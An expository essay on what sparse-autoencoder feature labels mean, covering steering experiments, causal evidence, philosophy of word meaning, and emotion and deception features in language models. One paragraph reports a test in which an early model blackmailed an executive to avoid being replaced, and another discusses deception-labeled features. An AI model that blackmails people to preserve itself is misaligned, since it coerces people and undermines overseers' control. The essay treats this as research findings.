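The researchers measured 100 features in each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and near zero in the last third, where output scores were highest. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, perhaps because they do intermediate work that isn't simply related to input or output tokens.

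Choosing features by output score made steering more successful. Without selection, each steered text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's promoted tokens. With only the highest-scoring features, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. This improvement partly follows from the selection method, because the output score also measures promoted tokens. AxBench, a more independent test, scores steered text for the intended concept, fluency and how well it follows instructions. Selection raised the average AxBench score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored about 1.07 in both comparisons.

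### Features whose effects depend on the context

Giving a feature an output label means assuming that it pushes the model towards roughly the same words each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing the changes in the logits. They used Gemma 2 2B and three kinds of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features. Very few features changed the logits in the same direction every time.

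The researchers explain some of this variation with a distinction from programming, between a value and a pointer to where a value is stored. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information. A feature for Paris, for instance, might matter in the same way to a question about capitals and to a comparison of tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature is tied to an operation the model performs on whatever the context contains.

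To find pointer-like features, the researchers gave the model tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of random words. If "attorney impair georgia all berry" came before "enlarged" earlier in the prompt, the model should write "enlarged" when the same five words appear again. A feature that helps with this copying can't always promote "enlarged", because the next prompt will have a different answer. As expected, the effects of these features were mostly scattered. The researchers selected value-like features with prompts about which countries cities are in. The effects of these features more often followed a pattern, though usually one with several directions.

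Of the features in these experiments, pointer-like features most resemble the loop counter. Neither a list of activating words nor a list of promoted words would explain them, and averaging their effects over many prompts might suggest that they do nothing. A labeler could arrive at a good label, such as "copies the word that came next last time", only by comparing each effect with the context in which it occurred. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be understandable and important to the model's behaviour but still not steer that behaviour reliably.

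### Whether effects help to predict activations

If a feature's effects show what it means, they should also help someone guess which new inputs will activate it. Gu and colleagues tested this with image features, where top activating examples can be especially ambiguous. For example, two features may be most active on the same part of the same photographs even though one responds to a pattern and the other to how dense the pattern is.

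The researchers changed a feature's activation on selected patches and used a separate network to turn the altered state back into an image. Increasing one bird feature made the tail feathers whiter. Judging from the original photographs alone, the feature could also have represented something else, such as the bird's pose or whether it was flying.

They then gave GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, different kinds of evidence about a feature, followed by two new photographs that were similar overall. The model had to choose the one that activated the feature more. The test covered 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs of photographs for each combination of dataset and image network. These are the percentages of correct answers for DINOv3, where guessing would give 50:

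| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written label from top examples | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top examples and interventions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All of these images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Interventions raised the score by only one or two points on the three specialized datasets, and lowered it on ImageNet, which has a much wider variety of objects. For the other image network, SigLIP 2, they raised it slightly on every dataset. Showing photographs with low activations helped considerably more than interventions and takes fewer resources. So interventions add some information beyond the examples, but a labeler who has only used top examples should probably try low-activation ones first.

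The extra information from interventions also seems hard to put into words. In a smaller test with 200 bird features, adding interventions to the top and low-activation photographs raised accuracy from 69.4 to 72.9 per cent when the model saw the images. When it saw only a one-sentence label based on the same images, accuracy stayed at about 67 per cent. The model may have written poor labels, or these features may correspond to visual details that people have no short description for.

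The interventions were not always reliable. When the researchers fed the altered images back into the network, the activation of a patch feature had moved in the intended direction only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for features of the whole image. An altered image may therefore show effects of the autoencoder or of the network that produced the image, as well as the effect of the feature.

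### Which evidence supports which claim

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about networks into claims about associations, claims about the effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case. In their example, the claim that certain activations predict when a model refuses a request is about an association. The claim that changing those activations makes the model refuse more often is about the effect of an intervention. The claim that the model would have refused this harmful request if one activation had been higher is about a particular case.

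Evidence of a weaker kind doesn't establish a stronger claim. Applied to features, their argument gives the following limits:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A label predicts activations on new text | The label separates active from inactive text | Whether the feature affects behaviour |
| Ablation changes the output on a set of prompts | This intervention matters on those prompts | Whether other parts of the network can do the same job |
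| Steering changes the output as its strength increases | The direction gives some control over the output | Whether the model itself uses the direction for that concept |

Ablation can mislead when two features carry the same information. Suppose two features each encode that "keys" is plural, and either is enough for the model to write "are". Ablating one has no effect, so a researcher who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters. If she steers one of them in a sentence about a single key and the model switches to "are", she may wrongly conclude that it is the only plural feature.

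In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that the wording of about half could imply more than the evidence supported. Some of the mismatches came from words such as "encodes", which may just be the field's usual vocabulary. The researchers also say that neither automated labels nor interventions can settle exactly what a feature means, and that doing so would take evidence about particular cases.

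Causal evidence is easier to get for a network than for most systems, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with only one activation changed and compare the outputs. The comparison shows the effect of changing that activation, which may differ from the effect of changing a single concept. If the feature's direction represents both refusal and politeness, changing the activation alters both.

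### States the model never enters by itself

Steering gives vivid evidence of what a feature does, but it can also produce effects that never occur when the model runs normally. Suppose a feature's activation never exceeds 8, and a neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(*f* − 10). On ordinary text, the neuron's output is always zero. If a researcher steers the feature to 20, the neuron's output becomes 10, and whatever it promotes will appear in the text. She may attribute this effect to the feature, although the neuron never activates without steering. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such connections hidden pathways.

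Even moderate values can push a model into an unnatural state if its natural states lie on a curve. If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would cut through the inside of the circle, where there are no days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore compares ordinary straight-line steering with steering that follows the shape of the model's natural states.

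Researchers can at least check how far an intervention moves a model's internal states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how a Gemma 3 model produces a statement of its own confidence. The states altered in its experiments differed from the originals no more than natural states differ from one another. The same interventions at the next token changed the states by a similar amount but had a very different effect on stated confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the results. Many steering experiments, including those of Ronge and colleagues with the "coff" feature, use much stronger changes to get a visible result.

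An intervention can also miss a real effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a feature, found in tests on small artificial models, whose direction was nearly the reverse of the one it was meant to match. Steering it the wrong way pushed the output below zero, and a ReLU then set the output to zero, so the feature appeared to do nothing. The study also notes that an autoencoder feature can have the right direction but never activate when it should. A researcher who only steered that feature would think it worked.

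Tests of how the network uses a feature cover a limited number of cases, so more than one description can fit the results, as with tests of activating inputs. A ranking of features by importance may also be a poor guide to the size of their effects. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a score based on activations can rank features without measuring how much an edit would change the output, and natural prompts reveal how the output depends on the model's state only for the kinds of variation those prompts contain.

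### A label with two halves

Researchers can narrow the choice of label by using a feature's activating inputs and its effects together. The inputs that activate the "coff" feature make "references to coffee" unlikely, and its effect on the choice between "coffin" and "casket" makes "words containing 'coff'" more likely. For the war feature, "competition in business" fits the inputs and "war" fits the outputs, so a label has to include both to fit all the evidence. Using both kinds of evidence also rules out some strange rival labels, because a label has to be right about what happens both before and after the activation.

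A label that covers both what activates a feature and what the feature does may describe a step in a process rather than name a concept. "Fires on business rivalry and promotes words for war" is such a description, much as "turns when the key turns and moves the bolt" describes part of a lock. For loop counters and pointer-like features, this kind of description may be the only accurate one. These labels are longer, and a feature may need a separate one for each circuit it takes part in.

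Some rival labels fit both a feature's inputs and its effects. The "giraffe" feature has the right inputs and the right effects, and only tracing shows that the drawing layers use neck length and furriness instead. The "horse" feature that fires on cows at night is harder to label. Tracing may show that the network treats the cow exactly as it treats a horse, which is a good reason to prefer the label "horse", but it can't show whether treating the cow that way is a mistake.

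## How human words get their meaning, and how features differ

A child who calls a cow a horse has made a mistake, and we can know this without examining the child's brain, because the English word "horse" doesn't apply to cows. If a similar standard applied to features, researchers could say whether it is also a mistake when a "horse" feature fires on a cow at night. Whether such a standard applies to features depends on where the standard for words comes from.

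### The feature, the output and the label

Suppose a language model is continuing a story about breakfast. It produces the word "coffee" while one of its features, which a researcher has labeled "references to coffee", has an activation of 6. The output and the label are English words, but the activation is a number inside the network. If the story goes on to describe coffee growing underground, a reader can object. If the feature also activates on "coffin", a colleague can object to the label. Both objections depend on what the words mean in English, which has no rule for when the feature's activation should be 6.

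The words in a feature's label would mean the same thing even if the feature represented nothing, so a meaningful label is not evidence that the feature has a meaning.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate the difference with an invented case. A neural network named SmartCredit gives Lucie a score of 550, and the bank's system automatically rejects her mortgage application. When she asks what 550 means, the bank says it is her credit score, and a very poor one. She asks what makes it a credit score, and the bank explains that training on millions of old cases brought the network's outputs closer and closer to the scores human assessors had given. With different data, the same program could have ended up rating people's political affiliation. Lucie then asks what the number 13,483 means in the output of a neuron in the middle of the network. The bank replies that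 it means nothing by itself, and that only the whole network gives the bank any information.

Lucie can't see how meaningless numbers could add up to an assessment of her finances. Her doubt isn't decisive, since the letters in "coffee" have no meaning individually and the word still does. But the bank's reply isn't well supported either. It explained 550 by the assessors' scores and the decisions that depend on the output. No assessor gave a score that corresponds to 13,483, and the bank bases no decisions on it, so that explanation isn't evidence about the neuron. The number might represent Lucie's income, something people have no word for, or nothing.

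### Attention and correction

Children learn most of their first words from people who already use them, and they attend to those people as well as to the objects around them. In experiments the psychologist Dare Baldwin published in the early 1990s, an adult looked at a toy in a bucket and said a new word while the child was looking at a different toy. Children of about 18 months took the word to name the toy in the bucket, whereas a learner who associated the word with whatever was in view would have chosen the other toy.

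Other people also correct children. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) cites a study in which about half of the attempts at speech by children between 12 and 18 months old led to repair, in which speakers deal with an error or a misunderstanding. Adults do this too, and in a study of several languages they attempted a repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

Schlangen argues that these exchanges matter because words come with norms. Someone who sees a tiger and wants to tell a friend about it in English *ought* to say "There is a tiger". Saying so commits her to other claims, such as that there is a four-legged animal. A friend who thinks the animal is a leopard can point out that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots. People can also dispute the norm itself. In 1893, the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although biologically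 they are fruit.

Schlangen distinguishes conforming to norms for using words from taking part in them. An image-captioning system that usually produces "tiger" for pictures of tigers conforms to a norm. A person can also give the norm as a reason, ask others for their reasons and reject a correction. To the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would never need correcting, Schlangen replies that this assumes the data contain a single set of correct answers. For a word like "weed" they probably don't, because people disagree about which plants are weeds.

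When Schlangen wrote this, he could fairly say that language systems only conformed to norms. Current chatbots defend their wording and accept corrections, so they at least appear to take part in the practice of using words under those norms. But even if a chatbot takes part, its features don't, because a user can't ask a feature why it fired the way they can ask the chatbot why it used the word "tiger".

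### The private diary

Wittgenstein's best-known argument about correctness, in §258 of the *Investigations*, concerns someone who writes "S" in a calendar each day he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation as he writes the sign, as if pointing to it inwardly. Wittgenstein objects that this could give "S" a meaning only if it enabled him to remember the connection between sign and sensation correctly in future. But nothing distinguishes remembering it correctly from seeming to. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here.

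The diarist might try to check one memory of the sensation against another. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true (§265). He then changes the case so that a manometer, an instrument for measuring pressure, shows that the diarist's blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S" (§270). The sign now has a use, because the diarist can tell without the instrument that his blood pressure is rising. However, it no longer seems to matter for this use whether he has identified the sensation correctly.

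A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that public checks also rely on someone's ability to recognise things. A traveler who checks her memory of a train time against a printed timetable has to trust her eyes. If people must trust recognition somewhere, Ayer argued, the diarist might as well trust his recognition of S. Defenders of Wittgenstein reply that concentrating on one sensation doesn't settle which future sensations would count as the same. Until something settles that, nobody can ask whether the diarist remembers correctly, so a reliable memory wouldn't solve his problem.

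The argument doesn't clearly show that other people are necessary. A castaway who names a species of bird can catch another bird and compare their feathers, so he can discover that he applied the name wrongly. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be enough for a language, but it does give him a difference between seeming right and being right, which the diarist lacks.

Like the sign in the diary, a feature occurs on some occasions and not others and comes without a definition. But its activation isn't private, since anyone with access to the model can record it, and nothing seems right or wrong to a feature. The manometer is a better comparison. If a feature's activation reliably goes with mentions of coffee, a researcher can use it to detect them, and when it fires on "coffin", her prediction is wrong. This gives her a standard for her own use of the activation, but it doesn't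 show that the network has the same standard.

A labeler can make the diarist's mistake by checking a label only against the top activating examples that suggested it. This is like checking a newspaper story by reading another copy of the same newspaper.

### Water, elms and other speakers

What a word applies to can also depend on facts the speaker doesn't know. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows this. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings when they say "water". But according to Putnam, the man on Earth is talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ, so what is in their heads doesn't determine what their words apply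 to.

Putnam also argued that other speakers help determine a word's meaning. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms, because some people in his community could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

The Twin Earth case can be adapted to neural networks. Suppose engineers on both planets train networks on identical text and end up with identical weights. Each network has a feature that fires on "water". If Putnam is right about words, readers on Earth will take one network's output to be about H₂O, and readers on Twin Earth will take the other's to be about XYZ. The features may also differ in content, because the training texts were written by people who drank different liquids, and no measurement of either network would reveal this difference.

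On externalist theories, meaning depends partly on the surroundings. Cappelen and Dever argue for an externalist account of AI systems, but they think existing accounts depend too much on what is peculiar to humans. To explain how SmartCredit can classify someone as "high risk", they adapt Kripke's theory of names, on which a name refers to a person through a causal chain going back to the original naming. The start of such a chain is easy to find for SmartCredit's output, because human assessors scored the old cases and training brought the outputs close to their scores. For the neuron with the output 13,483, nobody ever applied a term that the network could have learned to copy. An externalist could still look for a content in the neuron's causal history, but would need another starting point.

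### A word and a feature compared

A feature shares some of what supports a human word, but in a different form:

| | The word "coffee" | A "coffee" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | A speaker who wants to say something | The input and the network's weights |
| Effects | What listeners believe and do | Later activations and the output |
| History | Other people taught and corrected its use | Training adjusted weights to reduce the loss |
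| Users | Speakers who can give reasons for using it | Later layers that multiply the activation by weights |
| Standard | Usage that speakers share and can dispute | None that everyone accepts |

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) thinks that even a model's outputs lack most of what supports a human speaker's words. He says that when a person talks to a language model, only people enforce correctness and are accountable for what the model writes. He doesn't expect better models to change this. To make a commitment, a speaker needs a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction her, and Fenoglio says no behavioural test could show that a model has one. Some models can partly report on their own internal states, but he regards these reports as effects of the states, not commitments. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

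Fenoglio accepts that experiments can't refute his criterion, since it isn't about behaviour. The criterion is plausible as an account of promises and assertions, but not everything with content is part of a practice of asking for reasons. Bees don't ask one another for reasons, yet when a honeybee's dance indicates nectar in the wrong direction, many philosophers would say that it misrepresents where the nectar is. So features may lack the sort of meaning that words have and still represent something.

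### Training as a form of correction

Training might give features their meaning, much as parents teach children what words mean. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features can be functionally similar to concepts. Their main example is the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It activates most strongly only for this bridge, and amplifying it makes the model write about the bridge. They point out that a model will learn to distinguish this bridge from others only if doing so improves its predictions, and they compare this to the philosopher John Dewey's view that the test of an idea lies in its consequences.

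This is a real form of correction, but it applies to the output. Suppose a "horse" feature has an activation *a* on a cow at night, and a later layer multiplies it by a weight *w*, so that it contributes

$$s = w\,a$$

to the score of the word "saddle". If *a* is 2 and *w* is 3, it adds 6. If an addition of 3 would give better predictions, halving *a* or halving *w* would both achieve this. Halving *a* makes the feature respond less to the cow, while halving *w* leaves its response as it was. Training usually changes both, along with many other weights. A parent who corrects the word "horse" wants the child to change how she uses that word, whereas the training program only needs the output to improve.

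Human feedback is closer to ordinary correction than the loss is, because the loss also rewards a model for predicting false text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. A rater can therefore penalize an answer because it is false. But raters judge the model's answers, not its activations, and the model has no part in deciding whether a rating was fair.

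Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think such feedback may nevertheless connect a model's internal states to the world. In "The Vector Grounding Problem" (2023), they distinguish several meanings of "grounding", the term for whatever connects a word or an internal state to what it is about. They consider referential grounding central. For a state to be grounded in this sense, it must carry information about something, and the system's history must have given it the function of carrying that information, which brings their view close to teleosemantics. If raters prefer true answers, training can favor states that carry information about the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some language models' states can therefore be about the world, and that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

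If they are right, a feature could represent something incorrectly even though no speaker uses it. But this would not tell a labeler what a particular feature represents. Another difficulty is that if raters reward convincing falsehoods as well as truths, training may favor states that track what raters find convincing.

### Reference borrowed from text

A language model could also get its connection to the world from the people who wrote its training data. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) trace the idea behind this to the linguist Zellig Harris, who suggested in the 1950s that we can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. In 1957, J. R. Firth summarized the proposal as knowing a word "by the company it keeps", and acknowledged the influence of Wittgenstein's idea of meaning as use. Later programs used these contexts to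 represent each word as a list of numbers. In one famous case, taking the list for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

Wittgenstein's idea of use included the activity in which a word is spoken, not only the neighbouring words. In §2 of the *Investigations*, a builder calls out "slab" and his assistant brings him one. Text records only part of such an activity, but that part depends on the rest. People write that coffee is hot or that they spilled it because they have drunk and spilled coffee. If Putnam could talk about elms without being able to recognise one, a model might also produce sentences about elms by drawing on the usage of people who can. But Putnam meant to use the word as other English speakers did, and it is disputed whether a model belongs to a linguistic community in that way.

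Even if a model's words inherit their reference from human writers, its features may not, because those writers never used the features. A feature that responds to the word "elm" might get its content from that word, but the labeler would still have to decide whether the feature represents elms or the word "elm". The inherited reference doesn't settle this, because it belongs to the word rather than the feature.

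### Brain cells named after actors

Scientists name human brain cells in much the same way as features, so the contrast between words and features is not a contrast between people and machines. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from single cells in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One cell fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, as well as a drawing of her and her written name. It became known as the Halle Berry neuron. In 2021, OpenAI researchers found a comparable artificial neuron in CLIP, a network for images and text. It responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

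The name "Halle Berry neuron" has the same weakness as a label based on top activating examples. The researchers could show each patient only about a hundred pictures, so the cell may also have responded to many people and things that weren't in the set. Another cell in the study responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred together in the TV series *Friends*. In a later paper, Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated that such a cell might respond to 50 to 150 different people or objects.

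If the Halle Berry neuron also fired at a photograph of another actress, the patient could still use the name "Halle Berry" for only one of the two women. We would find out what he meant by the name from how he used it and whether he accepted corrections. The same distinction between an internal part and the public use of a word applies to language models, so a poor label for a feature is no evidence that the model as a whole doesn't understand the word in the label.

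### New words for machine concepts

If no English word fits a feature, researchers could invent one, as John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose in "We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary" (2025). They argue that people and models have different concepts and need new words to communicate about them. To teach a model a new word, they add it to the vocabulary with its own list of numbers, then train only those numbers on examples. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied.

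These words stand for concepts people already had, so the demonstrations don't show that people can learn a concept from a model. A 2023 study of the chess program AlphaZero, which Kim co-wrote, gives some evidence that they can. The researchers extracted concepts from the program and showed four grandmasters chess positions chosen to illustrate them. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind, having learned the concepts from examples without needing names for them.

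A new word would still need to be given a meaning. Suppose researchers invent "coffic" for whatever activates a certain feature and teach it to colleagues with twenty examples. The colleagues may agree on how to use the word and correct newcomers who misuse it, even though the feature responds to something slightly different. In a later paper on the method, Hewitt and colleagues found words that seem unrelated to people but have similar effects on a model, which is the reverse problem. An invented word avoids the misleading associations of "coffee", but researchers have to keep checking it against the feature.

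### What a "sadness" feature could represent

Labels that name states of mind are especially easy to misread, because "sadness" can describe a text, a person or a state of the network. Ronge and colleagues studied a feature in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B labeled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", and they count the label as a success. In a passage about a grieving woman, the feature fired strongly on words such as "grief" and "sorrow", and more weakly on words such as "heart" and "ache". Given the opening "The best thing that ever happened to me was", the model normally continued with a declaration of love, but with strong steering on this feature it wrote "the day I lost my sight".

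This evidence fits both a feature for text about sadness and a feature for a sad speaker or narrator. Two sentences could help distinguish them. "The word 'sadness' has seven letters" mentions sadness but gives no sign of a sad speaker, while "I haven't opened the curtains all week" suggests a sad speaker without naming any emotion. Activation on either sentence wouldn't show that the network itself is in a state like sadness. To predict what a grieving narrator will write next, a network needs to record the narrator's grief, as a novelist must, but it can do so without grieving itself.

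Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, investigated these possibilities in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words and then looked for a direction to match each one. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt it. The researchers averaged the model's internal states over those stories and subtracted the average over all emotions:

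$$\mathbf{v}_e = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_e - \bar{\mathbf{h}}$$

They then removed the main kinds of variation that also occurred in emotionally neutral text. Each resulting direction is a feature in the sense used here, though they chose its label before they found the direction.

The directions responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great, has taken some Tylenol and is no longer in pain. Raising the dose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000 increased the activation of the "terrified" direction in the later layers. The user doesn't sound frightened or use any words about fear, so the direction probably reflected the danger of the situation.

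The researchers also looked for directions that represent who has an emotion. In dialogues, they found one set for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other speaker's. The same sets worked for the user and the AI assistant and for two characters named only "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the researchers found no sign of a set specific to the assistant's own emotions.

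The researchers also did not find a direction that tracks a character's emotion continuously, including when the emotion isn't relevant to the text. They trained a classifier on dialogues that included hidden and unexpressed emotions. It chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, its top activating examples had little discernible emotional content. Because this counted against the label, the researchers hesitated to say that the classifier had found a lasting emotional state.

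These directions also affect behaviour. In a test where an early version of the model could use an executive's affair to avoid being replaced, it used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Amplifying the "desperate" direction made blackmail more frequent, and amplifying "calm" made it much less frequent. Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns "functional emotions", which they say don't imply any subjective experience.

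Critics question even that description. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the representations change Claude's output without reorganizing attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) considers the evidence strong for emotion concepts but not for complete artificial emotions. The results support "desperate" as a label for a concept that affects what the model writes next, but they don't establish that the model is desperate.

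### Deception labels and claims of experience

The wording of a label can determine what an experiment appears to show. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. During each trial, they either suppressed or amplified two to four randomly chosen autoencoder features whose labels mentioned deception or role play, such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty". The answer was yes in 96 per cent of the 50 trials with suppression and 16 per cent of the 50 with amplification.

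Amplifying these features made the model claim experience less often. Berg and colleagues argue that if the model were only playing a role when it made such claims, they should have become more common. They suggest that the model may instead be playing a role when it denies experience, but they don't claim that it is conscious.

This inference requires the features to control whether the model is sincere, which their labels don't establish. The label "Acts of deception and dishonesty" would also fit a feature that fires on stories about fraud, and suppressing that feature might only make the model less likely to mention fraud. Ronge and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which features labeled as relating to discrimination could affect discriminatory output, but not predictably increase or decrease it.

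Another of the labels refers to role play that conceals an artificial nature. Instructions to conceal this usually mention AI, so the feature may partly represent the subject of being an AI. Amplifying it could then make the model write the usual disclaimer that an AI has no experiences, while suppressing it could make the model answer as a human writer would. The possible readings give these predictions:

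| What the features do | Answer with suppression | Answer with amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model conceal a belief that it is conscious | Yes | No |
| Bring up the subject of being an AI | Yes | No |
| Make the model play a conscious character | No | Yes |

The experiment counts against the last reading, but it can't distinguish between the other two.

Other results give the researchers' interpretation some support. They applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The average score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and suppression scored higher in 28 of 29 categories. So the features affect more than talk about consciousness. But both scores come from steered versions of the model, so the gap alone doesn't show whether suppression made it more truthful or amplification made it less so. Repeating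 a misconception is also different from lying, so amplifying a feature for fiction or popular belief could lower the score without making the model conceal anything.

Without the instruction to focus on its own focusing, the model did not claim to have experiences under either kind of steering. This is some evidence against the view that the features only bring up the subject of being an AI, since we might expect suppressing that subject to have an effect without the instruction too. Perhaps the claims require both the suppression and a prompt that encourages meditative writing. A direct test would be to ask the steered model whether it has a body or what it ate for breakfast. It should deny having a body if suppression makes it sincere, but it may describe its breakfast if suppression makes it write like a person.

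Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also base its descriptions of experience on human writing without representing this as role play. Features for deception might then be inactive even though the descriptions were untrue. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, try to avoid the influence of human writing by training simple agents that start without a language. Each agent knows only its own state and has to communicate it to a partner through a few meaningless tokens. When the environment returned an echo of each message, the agents learned to detect when the echo didn't match what they had sent. Wu and Xiao call this "self-monitoring", which is also a human label. In one test of it, they replace the echo with the same agent's token from a different episode, to check whether the agents' response depends on the message they have just sent.
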